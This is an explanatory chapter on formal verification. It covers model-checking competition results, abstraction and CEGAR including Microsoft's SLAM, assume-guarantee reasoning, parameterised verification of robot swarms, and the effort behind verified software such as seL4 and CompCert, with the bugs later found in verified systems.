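A 64-bit register that can take any value has 2⁶⁴ states, but the BDD for this set is just the constant "true". A multiplier that stores nothing between calculations has only one state by the usual count, yet its BDDs grow exponentially with word length. Specialised tools can verify many large multipliers by translating the circuit into polynomial equations, and this method doesn't depend on the number of states either.

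The techniques above work because the sets of states in designed systems have a regular structure that can be compressed. Burch and colleagues observed that systems with many components often repeat the same pattern, and that the set of reachable states then tends to repeat it too. Most sets of states lack this regularity, and no notation can compress them much. There are 2 to the power 2³⁰ different sets of states over 30 yes-or-no variables, so almost all of them need about 2³⁰ bits, or 134 megabytes, to write down. Each additional variable doubles that size.

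A tool can also answer a question about a system without computing its states. Amat and colleagues report that in the 2023 Model Checking Contest, the tools together found 73 per cent of the requested numbers about state spaces but answered 98 per cent of the questions about whether a system can reach a given situation. Simplifying a model before the search also made a large difference. The tool Marcie alone answered 624 of 8,309 questions about general properties, such as whether a system can get stuck, but it answered 7,767 when another tool simplified the models first.

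### Results of the latest competitions

Three competitions cover most of the field. The Hardware Model Checking Competition tests tools on circuits, and SV-COMP tests them on programs, mostly in C. The Model Checking Contest uses Petri nets, which describe a concurrent system as places that hold tokens and transitions that move them. The table gives the results of the leading tool in each category. For the Model Checking Contest, the results are counts of individual answers, and the totals are calculated from the number of models and questions.

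| Competition | Category | Tasks or answers | Solved by the leading tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware 2025 | Safety, bit by bit | 330 | 274 (83%) |
| | Liveness | 264 | 220 (83%) |
| | Safety, with whole words | 330 | 267 (81%) |
| | Safety, with memory arrays | 310 | 165 (53%) |
| SV-COMP 2026 (C) | Memory safety | 4,145 | 3,834 (92%) |
| | Termination | 2,146 | 1,780 (83%) |
| | No arithmetic overflow | 8,218 | 6,700 (82%) |
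| | Concurrent programs | 3,124 | 2,513 (80%) |
| | Error location unreachable | 14,375 | 8,053 (56%) |
| | Software systems | 4,394 | 1,920 (44%) |
| Model Checking Contest 2026 | Reachability | 62,496 | 60,138 (96%) |
| | Upper bounds on tokens | 31,248 | 29,982 (96%) |
| | General properties | 9,765 | 9,187 (94%) |
| | Linear-time logic (LTL) | 62,496 | 58,135 (93%) |
| | Branching-time logic (CTL) | 62,496 | 46,079 (74%) |
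| | Size of the state space | 7,812 | 5,490 (70%) |

The hardware competition gives each tool one hour per task, on 16 processor cores with 120 gigabytes of memory. *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) reports that 86 of the 594 bit-level tasks and 171 of the 640 word-level tasks were not solved by any tool. The organisers don't classify the unsolved tasks, but at least 108 of the 171 must involve arrays, which model memory, because the best tool on word-level tasks without arrays left only 63 of them unsolved. An invariant for a circuit with arrays may have to describe the contents of every address, which is hard to express in short clauses.

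Bit-level tools in the hardware model checking competition must also supply a certificate for every safety property they prove. A separate program checks each certificate, so users can trust this simple checker instead of a complicated search program. *Introducing certificates to the hardware model checking competition* (Froleyks, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the checker rejected 9 of 992 certificates in the 2024 edition, the first to make certificates mandatory. The organisers' companion paper, *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (2025), reports that checking them took little extra time, and that rIC3 outperformed the previous leader, ABC, even though ABC produced no certificates.

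SV-COMP is much larger, and its limits are tighter. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes 36,402 tasks with C programs. Tools have 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory for each task. The overall winner, UAutomizer, solved 45 per cent of the tasks. CPAchecker solved 59 per cent but came second because the scoring weights each category separately.

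Tools do worst on the software systems category, whose code comes from Linux device drivers, the BusyBox and coreutils command-line tools, a C library from Amazon Web Services, and other programs in actual use. It includes 836 tasks from Intel's TDX module, which isolates virtual machines from one another. The report doesn't analyse why tools fail on particular tasks, but real programs tend to be long and to use both pointers and complicated data structures, while many other tasks focus on one difficulty.

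Some verifiers also reported incorrect programs as correct. UAutomizer and Symbiotic each did so three times, and one newcomer did so 22 times in the concurrency category alone. A correct proof earns 2 points, while a wrong one loses 32. Three errors among more than 16,000 solved tasks is a low rate, but a sound method should produce none, and these errors show that an implementation can be unsound even if its algorithm is sound.

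The Model Checking Contest uses 147 models in 1,953 versions, many of which differ only in size. Each tool gets 16 gigabytes of memory and 30 or 60 minutes per run, usually to answer a batch of questions. In *Model Checking Contest, Results for 2026*, Kordon, Dal Zilio and colleagues (2026) report that the tools together found 79.01 per cent of the answers. This figure seems to exclude answers that only one tool found, because they also report that a single tool, Tapaal, found 200,985 answers, or 85 per cent of the total.

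Amat and colleagues looked at which models were hardest in 2023. Most of the hardest models for upper-bound questions were unbounded, meaning tokens can pile up without limit and the system has infinitely many states. The hardest models for general properties were very large nets. For CTL, they were mostly models whose state space no tool could compute. For six models, no tool could determine even one of the four numbers that describe the size of the state space.

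### Two cases from practice

Engineers at Amazon Web Services check designs in the specification language TLA+. In 2015 Chris Newcombe and colleagues described a 939-line model of the protocol that the DynamoDB database uses to keep copies of data consistent. The model's author ran the model checker TLC on ten machines, each with eight cores and 23 gigabytes of memory. TLC found a fault that design reviews, code reviews and extensive testing had missed. The fault could lose data if failures and recoveries happened in a particular order, and the shortest run that exposed it had 35 steps.

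The model checker TLC lists states one by one, so engineers usually restrict a model to a few servers and a few requests. If TLC finds no fault, the result applies only to systems of that size, and to the design, not the program that implements it. Amazon's engineers considered this worthwhile because protocol faults often show up with only a few participants.

The second case is intersymbol_conv, a signal-processing circuit and one of twelve designs from the hardware competition that *Enhancing Word-Level Property Directed Reachability with LLM-Driven Semantic Guidance* (2026) tests. Three other tools ran out of time on it, and a version of IC3 without guidance took 613.64 seconds. When a language model suggested predicates, which are statements about the circuit's variables that the search can use, the proof took 3.06 seconds. The circuit and its states were the same in both runs, so the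 suggested predicates made the search about 200 times faster. Guidance helped less on other designs, and the older tool AVR still performed well on several small processor designs.

### What competition results can predict

Competitions are good at measuring progress because they can run old and new tools on the same tasks. In 2023, every category winner of the Model Checking Contest did better than the previous year's winner on the new tasks. In 2026, the 2025 winners together found about as many confirmed answers as all the 2026 entrants combined, and Kordon and colleagues called the year "evolution, not revolution". It is harder to tell which technique caused an improvement because, as *IC3-Evolve* notes, a model checker also contains a preprocessor and a SAT solver, and either can change the result.

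The percentages in the table depend on how the organisers select tasks. The hardware competition's organisers started with 20,532 candidates, removed 5,412 that every tool had solved within ten seconds, and then limited how many could come from each source. The success rates would have been higher if they had kept the easy tasks. The Model Checking Contest's organisers have also made it harder on purpose. *Model Checking Contest results for 2025* (Kordon, Hulin-Hubard and colleagues, 2025) reports that they brought back formulas that fewer than three tools had solved in 2024.

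Other choices make the results look better than they would on an unfamiliar system. SV-COMP publishes its tasks, and teams can run their tools on them repeatedly and fix problems before the final evaluation. The Model Checking Contest keeps new models secret until it has selected them, but it generates most of its formulas at random because few models come with requirements. In 2023, about 70 per cent of the LTL formulas were false. A single counterexample refutes a false formula, so a success rate of 93 per cent on such a mixture doesn't mean that a tool can prove 93 per cent of true requirements.

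An engineer therefore can't use the table to estimate whether a new system can be verified. A success rate of 83 per cent on selected circuits doesn't mean that the next circuit has an 83 per cent chance of being verifiable, and it is even less informative about a different kind of system. The AutonomousCar and RobotManipulation models in the Model Checking Contest are Petri nets, which suit discrete steps and explicit rules. A controller that computes its actions from camera images can't practically be translated into a Petri net, and researchers test tools for neural networks in separate competitions.

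## How abstraction and composition shrink the problem, and when they fail

Search tools can handle larger systems when the problem is made smaller first. Abstraction replaces a system with a simpler one that allows at least all of its behaviours. Compositional verification checks the components separately and derives a property of the whole system from the results. Both have been used to verify systems that tools could not search directly, but a person or an algorithm has to find the right details to keep in the abstraction, or the right assumptions to make about the other components when checking one of them.

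### Why a proof about a simpler system carries over

An abstraction sorts the states of a system into groups and treats each group as a single abstract state. The abstract model has a step from one group to another whenever some state in the first can step to some state in the second. Every run of the original system therefore has a matching run in the abstract model. So if an exhaustive search of the abstract model finds no collision between two robots, they cannot collide in the original system either, provided that no group mixes collisions with safe states.

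In the ten-robot warehouse, ignoring the battery flags merges every 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states into one abstract state, which reduces the total from 10²³ to 10²⁰. This discards nothing relevant to collisions, because the reservation rule does not use the battery flags.

The argument works for requirements that every run must meet, but not for requirements that at least one run must meet. For example, an abstract floor plan that merges the cells on the two sides of a wall may contain a route to the charger that no robot can take.

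A violation in the abstract model may also be spurious, meaning that the original system can't produce it. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) gives the example of a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. If the abstraction merges green and yellow into "go", the abstract light can step from "go" to "go" forever and never turn red again, although the actual light always does.

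### Refining an abstraction

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) uses spurious counterexamples to identify which details to put back into an abstract model. A model checker first searches the abstract model for violations. If it finds none, the original system is correct. If it finds one, the tool tries to replay it on the original system. The fault is real if the replay succeeds. Otherwise, the failed replay shows which group of states was too coarse, and the tool splits that group and starts again.

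Clarke and his co-authors illustrate the split with a program whose only variable takes the values 1 to 12, which the abstraction sorts into four groups of three. The model checker reports a path through all four groups. On replay, the program reaches the third group only at the value 9, which has no step to the fourth. The abstraction includes a step between those groups because 7 leads to the fourth, but the program can't reach 7 on this path. Separating 7 from 9 removes the spurious path.

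The method also chooses the first abstraction automatically, using the conditions that the program tests. Two variables x and y with three values each have nine combinations, but if the program only tests whether x = y, x < y and y = 2, the abstraction needs only five groups, one for each possible set of results. Finding the smallest split at each later step is NP-hard, so the tool uses a fast rule that may split groups more than necessary. If the system is finite and the violations are paths or loops, the process always ends because groups can't be split forever, though in the worst case it ends with the original system.

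On small designs, the method made little difference. For ten properties of a bus that connects computer components, it reduced the time from 2,343 to 546 seconds. The largest test was a Fujitsu multimedia processor described in about 61,500 lines of code. Fujitsu's engineers, who knew the design, had already done most of the shortening by hand, cutting the description to about 10,600 lines with some 500 registers, but two leading model checkers still failed on it. Clarke and colleagues abstracted 144 variables, refined the result three times and found a fault that nobody had noticed.

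### Microsoft's device drivers

CEGAR's best-known use is checking Windows device drivers, the programs that let the operating system control hardware. Microsoft's SLAM engine checks whether a driver follows the rules for calling Windows functions. One rule requires a driver to strictly alternate between acquiring and releasing a lock.

Suppose a driver acquires the lock if x > 0, copies some data, and then releases the lock if x > 0. SLAM builds an abstract program with the same branches and calls as the driver, but with a single yes-or-no variable for whether the lock is held. Since this program doesn't contain x, it may take either branch at each test. The model checker finds a run that releases the lock without acquiring it. SLAM translates this run into a formula, which requires x > 0 to be false at the first test and true at the second. No value of x satisfies it, so SLAM adds the variable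 "x > 0" and searches again. The new abstract program has only two yes-or-no variables in place of x, the lock and all the copied data. It has no violation, which proves that the driver follows the rule.

A C program can have infinitely many states, so this loop may run forever. *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* reports that it still reached a definite result in over 96 per cent of cases on large classes of drivers. In *SLAM2* (2010), Ball, Bounimova and colleagues tested 69 drivers against 83 properties, or 5,727 checks. They counted runs that ended without a useful result as false alarms. For drivers that used an older Windows interface, the new version of the engine reduced the false alarm rate from 25.7 per cent to under 4 per cent. For a newer interface, the rate was under 0.05 per cent. Microsoft then required its own Windows 7 drivers to pass the tool before release.

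The developers also found that the first version of SLAM had sometimes declared a driver correct without proving it. Its abstraction left out some of the driver's possible steps, so the theorem about abstract models no longer applied. Ball and colleagues call this "false verification" and describe it as a real but little acknowledged problem. They also compared SLAM2 with Yogi, another Microsoft engine. On drivers for the older interface, SLAM2 found 18 real defects that Yogi missed and missed two that Yogi found.

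SLAM's success depended on a lot of human work. A driver can't run without Windows, so the team wrote simplified versions of the Windows functions by hand. Each version should allow every result that the real function could return, and if it doesn't, the proof may miss a fault. People also had to write the rules, which eventually numbered more than 470. A senior manager remarked early on that this took a PhD, though summer interns later wrote rules that found real bugs. Microsoft could justify the work because thousands of drivers use the same functions.

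The rules were also well suited to abstraction because most depend only on the order of a driver's calls and a few facts about its data. A driver can obey all of them and still print the wrong page. If a requirement depended on most of the data, refinement would have to add most of it back to the abstraction.

### Checking components separately

A component rarely meets its requirement in every possible environment, so compositional verification has to state what each component assumes about the others. Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008), in *Learning to divide and conquer*, write ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ for the claim that every system that contains component M and satisfies assumption A also has property P. With M₁ ‖ M₂ for two components running together, the simplest assume-guarantee rule has two premises and a conclusion:

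1. ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩
2. ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩
3. Therefore ⟨true⟩ M₁ ‖ M₂ ⟨P⟩

"True" means there is no assumption. The rule is sound because M₂ ensures A in any system it belongs to, and M₁ satisfies P in any system where A holds.

For example, two clients, such as robots that use the same cell, might share a resource through a server. Each client requests the resource, waits for the server to grant it, uses it, and then releases it. M₁ consists of the clients, M₂ is the server, and P requires that the clients never hold the resource at the same time. Assumption A is that the server grants the resource to a client only when the other doesn't hold it. A model checker can verify that the clients satisfy P under assumption A without modeling the server's internals, and then verify that the server satisfies A without modeling the clients, so it never has to search the joint states of the clients and server.

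This saves work only if A is much simpler than M₂. The rule always works if A is a full description of M₂, but then the first premise amounts to checking the whole system. The hard part is no longer searching joint states but finding a small assumption that is strong enough for M₁ and still true of M₂. Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998) found in *You assume, we guarantee* that the approach's success on large problems depended critically on constructing suitable simplified modules.

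Păsăreanu and her co-authors automated the construction with L*, an algorithm that learns an unknown automaton through queries. L* generates an assumption, and a model checker tests both premises. If one fails, the counterexample either reveals a real fault in the system or provides information that L* uses to correct the assumption. Each new assumption is larger than the last, and the process is guaranteed to end for finite systems.

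The size of the assumption depends heavily on which messages it may mention. In the client-server example, the clients and server exchange eight kinds of message: a request, a grant, a denial and a cancellation for each client. When the assumption could refer to all eight, L* learned one with eight states, but three states were enough when it could refer only to grants and cancellations. The researchers therefore started with a few messages and added others when a counterexample turned out to be spurious, much as CEGAR does with variables.

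### Does splitting a system help?

Generating assumptions automatically made it possible to test assume-guarantee reasoning without depending on the skill of the person writing them. In *Breaking up is hard to do*, Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008) tried every way of dividing each system in a set of concurrent systems into two parts, and checked properties of each system with two verifiers, FLAVERS and LTSA. They then increased the number of repeated components to compare how far assume-guarantee reasoning and checking the whole system at once could scale. Assume-guarantee reasoning could verify a property on a larger system in only a few cases, and then the system was only a few sizes larger. They called the results discouraging. Their 2006 version of the paper described the results as preliminary but concluded that they raised doubts about the method's usefulness.

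Păsăreanu and colleagues read the earlier version more favourably. It covered four properties of a simulated petrol station and nine of Chiron, a user-interface system. They write that for most of these properties, learning did better than checking the whole system and produced assumptions with a single state. Both readings can be correct, because a method can use fewer resources at a given size without being able to handle much larger systems. If each additional component multiplies the number of states by five, a tool that needs a tenth of the memory can handle only one more component.

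Their own experiments used some of the harder properties from that study, along with flight software for NASA's Mars rovers, in which several users compete for resources. Each run had a limit of 30 minutes and one gigabyte of memory. The table compares the whole-system check with the improved learning method, which starts with few messages.

| System | Repeated components | Whole system | Learned assumptions |
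|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol station | 5 customers | 0.78 s | 46.90 s |
| Chiron, first property | 5 artists | 1.20 s | 6.56 s |
| Chiron, second property | 5 artists | 1.53 s | No result |
| Mars rover | 4 users | 1.46 s | 13.68 s |
| Mars rover | 5 users | 27.73 s | 35.23 s |
| Mars rover | 6 users | Out of memory | 91.82 s |

Checking the whole system was faster in 15 of the 16 cases they ran, including the smaller sizes left out here. In the remaining case, the rover with six users, only the learning method finished. Its time grew by a factor of about 2.6 with each additional user, while the time to check the whole system rose from 1.46 seconds with four users to 27.73 seconds with five. Composition may therefore help only near the size at which checking the whole system fails. Without the restriction to a few messages, the learning method finished only one of the 16 cases.

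Choosing where to divide a system is itself a search problem. For these experiments, the researchers generated the possible orders of the components and picked the one with the smallest interfaces, but some larger systems had too many orders to generate.

Both studies tested automatically generated assumptions for existing designs, on small models and with tools that are nearly twenty years old. They show that dividing a system doesn't by itself remove the exponential growth. They leave open how composition performs when engineers design a system to be verified in parts, or when a person or an AI system proposes the assumption.

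### Any number of identical agents

Parameterised verification proves a property for every number of agents at once. It often relies on a cutoff, as in the earlier experiment, where checking two robots was enough to verify fleets of any size.

The warehouse example shows why a cutoff can exist. Suppose two robots in a fleet of a thousand collide. If we remove the other 998 from the record of that run, the controller would still have granted the remaining two the same reservations, because removing robots only removes claims on cells. The two would therefore also collide if they were alone in the warehouse. So if two robots alone on the floor can never collide, wherever they start, no fleet of any size can have a collision.

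A cutoff depends on the property being checked. In a ring of four one-way cells, two or three robots always leave a free cell for one of them to move into, but four robots block each other forever. A check with two robots would miss this gridlock.

Kouvaros describes conditions, worked out with Alessio Lomuscio, under which an algorithm can find a cutoff. If all agents act in step, a cutoff always exists and a procedure can compute it. If they act at their own pace and communicate by broadcast, a sound and complete technique finds a cutoff whenever one exists. Some systems have no cutoff, but these often involve cycles whose possible number of repetitions depends on the exact number of agents, which is unusual in practice. The resulting tool, MCMAS-P, was the first to verify, for any number of robots, the algorithms that robot swarms use to gather or forage. The researchers later extended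 the approach to swarms with some faulty robots and developed a method to compute the highest ratio of faulty to working robots that a swarm can tolerate.

These results depend on symmetry: every agent must be a copy of the same template, so that a statement about one pair of agents holds for every other pair. Kouvaros and Lomuscio relax this to allow several templates, such as one for robots that search and another for robots that carry, with any number of copies of each. But if every agent has its own template, a cutoff can't reduce the number of agents to check, because none of them are copies.

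Learned agents can have this symmetry in a limited sense. A thousand robots running the same trained network with fixed parameters are copies of one program. They lose the symmetry if each robot keeps learning from its own experience, or if a developer trains each one for a different customer. Even with identical networks, the template has to describe how the network responds to every input, and a robot's memory may hold a huge number of different histories. Kouvaros lists verifying systems with any number of neural-network agents as future work.

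### Composing certificates

The same questions arise for systems that change continuously, such as vehicles or power grids. Engineers often prove these stable with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and always falling until the system gets there. The function serves as a certificate that others can check without solving the system's equations. Its input grows with the number of subsystems, so *Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems* (2023) builds it from separate functions for the parts.

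Whether the parts fit together depends on how strongly they affect each other. Suppose two robots each reduce their own positioning error, x or y, but also disturb each other with strength c ≥ 0:

x′ = −x + cy and y′ = −y + cx

Here x′ and y′ are the rates of change. Each robot is stable alone. For the pair, let V = x² + y². V changes at the rate −2(x² + y²) + 4cxy. Since 2xy is never larger than x² + y², this rate is at most −2(1 − c)V. If c is below 1, V always falls and the pair is stable. If c = 1.5 and both errors start at 1, they grow without limit, although neither robot has changed. If only the first robot disturbs the second, the pair is stable for every c.

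Control engineers call this kind of condition a small-gain condition. *Computing Lyapunov functions using deep neural networks* (2020) uses one to identify systems whose Lyapunov function is a combination of functions for the subsystems. Each of these functions has far fewer variables, which makes the full Lyapunov function easier for a neural network to represent.

In *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, Capucci and Myers (2026) put these certificates and the assume-guarantee rule into one mathematical framework. For a machine that moves in discrete steps, any input that meets the assumption must take a safe state to another safe state, and every safe state must produce an output that meets the guarantee. A system built by wiring such machines together is safe if the parts' guarantees and the assumption about the outside world together imply each part's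 assumption. Under a second rule, for abstraction, a system that maps onto a simpler one with a certificate inherits that certificate.

In the continuous version, each component has a function φ of its state x, and φ's rate of change may be at most α(a) − κ(φ(x)). The term α(a) limits how much the input a can push φ up, and κ(φ(x)) is the rate at which φ falls without any input. Connecting components uses up some of this decay, and the stability proof works only if enough remains. In the two-robot example, the connection uses up the fraction c of the decay.

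Capucci and Myers present theory and leave practical implementations to future work. An engineer can use their framework to determine what to check when connecting certified parts, but still has to find the certificate for each part. Their assume-guarantee rules cover only requirements that a system stay within a set of safe states, and they plan to extend the rules to more general temporal properties.

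### What makes a system decomposable

Narrow interfaces keep assumptions small. The server and clients exchanged eight kinds of message, and the proof needed only four. Software agents that send each other text have a much wider interface, so a useful assumption would have to describe which possible messages could lead the recipient to do harm. Dividing a neural network into its layers doesn't help much either, because each layer may pass thousands of numbers to the next and usually has no requirement of its own.

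When components are weakly coupled, a proof about one need not depend on all the others. In the warehouse, two robots affect each other only when they need the same cell. If all the robots shared a battery, each robot's power supply would depend on the whole fleet, and an assumption about one neighbour would no longer be enough for a local proof.

The property also has to be local. A collision involves only two robots and one cell, so short clauses were enough for the fleet's invariant. Similarly, SLAM can check most driver rules separately for each function through which Windows calls the driver. A requirement that the warehouse ship every order by evening cannot be divided this way, because one delayed robot can hold up many others.

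Designers can influence how easy a system is to verify. Microsoft wrote rules for its newer driver interface while still designing the interface, and if a rule was awkward to express, the designers tried to change the interface. That may be one reason SLAM2 did so much better on drivers that use it.

A design can even remove the need for assumptions about a learned component. Suppose a neural network on each robot chooses which cells to request, while a conventional controller grants reservations and a simple mechanism stops the robot from entering a cell it hasn't reserved. A verifier can replace the network with an abstraction that may request any neighbouring cell at any time. The proof about claims already covers these requests, so the robots never collide, whatever the network has learned. But the abstraction can't be used to prove that every robot eventually reaches its destination,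 because it also allows the network never to make a request. That proof requires information about what the network actually does.

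## What hand-written proofs of software cost and what they missed

The warehouse proof concerned a rule for granting reservations. A real controller is a program of perhaps several thousand lines running on an operating system, and a mistake in any of those lines could break the rule. Since the 2000s, a few teams have used proof assistants to verify programs of that size in full, and until recently people wrote most of the proofs. The teams recorded how much work the proofs took, and other researchers have since tested and attacked several of the finished systems.

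### What the seL4 team proved

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware. It manages access to memory and the processor, passes messages between programs, and stops programs from interfering with each other. A fault in the kernel can undermine the protection of every program on the machine.

The seL4 team wrote a specification in Isabelle of what each kernel operation must do, and proved that the C code refines it. The specification is therefore a hand-written abstraction of the code. For example, it lets the kernel run any thread that is ready, while the C code picks one by a fixed rule. The team placed a more detailed specification between the two so it could prove two smaller steps instead of one large one.

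*Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) explains that this proof rules out whole classes of faults, such as buffer overflows, and guarantees that every kernel operation finishes. A compiler could still introduce faults when translating the C code, so the team later added an automatic check that the machine code matches the C. The team also proved that no program can change data or read another program's data without permission. These proofs were much easier because they used the abstract specification instead of the code. Refinement then extends the results to the machine code, although confidentiality needs extra care because it involves comparing several runs.

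### Size and effort

Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counts 8,700 lines of C in the kernel, of which the original proof covered 7,500. The proof has about 200,000 lines. According to *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post by seL4 developer Gernot Heiser on his blog microkerneldude, people wrote only 165,000 of these and tools generated the rest. The usual figure for the effort is 20 person-years, but Heiser writes that only 11 of these went into verifying seL4 itself. Much of the rest went into reusable proof libraries.

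In a talk soon after the proof was finished, Heiser (2009) estimated that a team could repeat the verification in six person-years. Testing had found 16 faults in the kernel. Verification found 160 in the C code, about 150 in the design and another 150 in the specification, so about a third were in the description of what the kernel should do. A failed proof can reveal that a specification contradicts itself or the code, but if the specification and the code share a misunderstanding, the proof will still succeed.

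The table compares seL4 with three other projects. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program allows. CertiKOS is a hypervisor, which lets several operating systems share a computer. Verdi is a framework for verified distributed systems. Its developers used it to verify Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of data consistent across computers. The figures for CompCert and CertiKOS come from *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), and those for Verdi come from the University of Washington, where its developers worked.

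| System | Program | Proof | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines | 200,000 lines | 20 person-years, including libraries |
| CompCert | Counted with the proof | 42,000 lines in total | 3 person-years |
| CertiKOS | 2,000 lines | 18,500 lines | 1 person-year |
| Raft in Verdi | About 1,000 lines | About 35,000 lines, with some invariants still unproved | No figure |

Fisher and colleagues give two likely reasons why CompCert took so much less work than seL4. A compiler's specification is short because the output only has to preserve the meaning of the input, whereas a kernel's specification has to describe every operation. A compiler also works in separate passes, and CompCert's developers could prove each of its more than ten passes correct on its own.

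Many papers compare projects by lines of proof per line of code, a ratio Heiser calls meaningless. His example is a function that sorts a list. A weak specification requires only that the output has the right length and is in order, so a function that always returns 0, 1, 2 and so on would satisfy it. A full specification also requires the output to contain each number exactly as often as the input does. The code is the same, but the second proof is longer. A low ratio may therefore mean that a team had better tools or that it proved less.

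### How effort grows with the specification

In *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* (2015), Matichuk, Murray and colleagues investigated how the size of a proof depends on the size of the statement it proves. They measured 15,018 lemmas, or intermediate theorems, from six Isabelle projects with more than 215,000 lines of proof. Four of the projects were parts of the seL4 proof. The other two concerned a Java-like programming language and several SAT solvers.

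The researchers defined the size of a statement as the number of distinct definitions it depends on, directly or through other definitions. They measured the size of a proof as the number of lines needed to prove the lemma and all the lemmas it relies on, excluding earlier libraries. In all six projects, proof size grew roughly with the square of statement size. R², which is 1 when the curve accounts for all the variation, ranged from 0.15 to 0.85. The worst fit came from a project in which many lemmas mentioned large definitions that their proofs never used. When the researchers left such definitions out, R² rose to between 0.73 and 0.94.

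For the part of the proof that establishes seL4's invariants, the fitted curve for a statement with S definitions is

lines of proof ≈ 0.04325 S² − 4.399 S + 100.4

The main theorem of this part has S = 949. The curve gives about 35,000 lines for that value, and the actual proof has 32,214. If S doubles to 1,898, the curve gives about 148,000 lines, 4.2 times its estimate for S = 949.

Klein and colleagues report that person-weeks of effort grew linearly with lines of proof across the parts of the seL4 project, with an R² of 0.91. If that continued to hold, and proof length kept growing with the square of specification size, a kernel with twice the specification would take about 44 person-years instead of 11, and one with ten times the specification would take 1,100. These figures extrapolate far beyond the data, but they explain why a team that can verify a small kernel can't verify a large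 operating system just by hiring a few more people.

The growth is quadratic probably because every kernel operation has to preserve every invariant. Doubling both the operations and the invariants quadruples the number of combinations to prove. This is still far slower growth than state explosion.

A project manager can't yet use the study to predict how much effort a new proof will take. The better fit requires knowing which definitions a proof uses, which is only certain once the proof exists. The coefficient of S² also varied by a factor of nearly 700 across the six projects, so statements of the same size can need proofs of very different lengths. Klein and colleagues report that a later study of about 200 entries from an archive of Isabelle proofs found a good quadratic fit for only about 50. The entries that fitted best were mostly about software verification, which suggests that the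 pattern is typical of such proofs but not of proofs in general.

Dividing a program into modules could reduce the effort of proving it correct. If effort grows with the square of the specification's size, splitting a specification into ten equal, independent parts means each part takes a hundredth of the original effort, and all ten together take a tenth. In practice the parts need extra specifications for their interfaces, and someone has to prove that they work together. Heiser doubts that this would help with seL4, where "almost everything is connected to everything else". CompCert's passes are much closer to being independent.

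### Changing a verified program

Changing the code can invalidate the proof, and the seL4 team found during development that the number of changed lines poorly predicted how much of the proof they had to redo. Adding a system call that combined a few existing ones took a day of programming and less than a week of proof. A new way for programs to reply to messages affected less than 5 per cent of the code but took about a person-year to verify, or 17 per cent of the original proof effort. It broke invariants that other parts of the proof relied on, so the team had to repair them throughout the kernel.

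The proof has also kept growing. By 2017 it had more than 600,000 lines, while the kernel still had only about 10,000 lines of C. Much of the growth came from the new security proofs, but the team also had to update existing proofs for new features and processors. Improving performance adds work too, because programmers often write a separate, faster version of a common operation, and Fisher and colleagues point out that each version is more code to verify. Most of the verified systems they surveyed were somewhat slower than unverified ones, because their developers stopped optimising when the speed was good enough.

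Automation has reduced the effort of proving software correct but has not eliminated it. In the language Dafny, programmers write specifications and hints, and a solver tries to fill in the proof. Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experienced Dafny users and concluded that such tools remain rare in everyday software development because they still take so much effort. More recent experiments test whether AI systems can take over this work.

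### Bugs in verified distributed systems

The seL4 proof relies on assumptions about what it doesn't cover. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, it assumes, among other things, that the hardware works as advertised, that the assembly code manages the memory caches correctly, and that about 1,200 lines of boot code leave the kernel in a valid initial state. The model also leaves out time, so the proof doesn't rule out programs leaking secrets through how long an operation takes.

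Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for faults behind such assumptions in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They spent more than eight months reviewing and testing IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep copies of data on several servers. Each system has between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of program and proof. They found 16 bugs, of which eleven were in or around the shim layer, the code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Two others were in specifications and three were in the verification tools.

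Many of the shim-layer bugs came from wrong assumptions about how networks and disks behave. Verdi's server was written as if a client's request would always arrive in one piece, and it crashed when only part of one arrived. It also deleted its old backup before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Chapar's servers accepted the same network message twice, and the second copy could overwrite newer data with older data. The warehouse could fail in the same way. If the message "robot A has left the cell" arrives a second time after A has returned, the controller will free the cell and may send another robot into it. The proof about claims would still be valid, but it assumes that the controller has the robots' correct locations.

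One bug showed up in verified code. A server ran out of stack memory when it had to help another catch up on more than 500,000 requests, because the function that collected the missing requests called itself once for each of them. The proof that the function returned the right answer assumed unlimited memory.

The specification bugs could have let incorrect programs pass verification. IronFleet's server carried out each request only once, even if the request was repeated. The researchers disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification because the specification didn't require the feature. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this and didn't consider the feature part of the guarantee. This disagreement is a risk because a programmer who assumes that it is part of the guarantee will build a faulty application on a correctly verified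 server. In Chapar, a check in one client program repeated a condition that the program had just tested, so the check could never fail.

Two of the three tool bugs were more serious because they could make IronFleet's verifier accept incorrect programs. SLAM and some of the software verifiers at SV-COMP had the same kind of unsoundness.

But the researchers found no mistakes in how the systems implemented their protocols, although they had specifically looked for them. Such protocols are hard to implement, and the researchers found many such bugs even in mature unverified systems. The proofs seem to have removed the faults they were meant to remove. The bugs that remained were concentrated in a few hundred lines at the edge of the verified code, where ordinary testing works well. The researchers built testing tools for these lines that detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The study covered only three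 research prototypes, so it can't show how often such faults occur in verified software generally.

### Random tests of CompCert

A larger experiment on compilers had a similar result. In 2011 Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and colleagues reported on Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. If two compilers translate the same program and the compiled programs behave differently, at least one compiler has a bug. The method found 325 bugs in C compilers, including some in CompCert.

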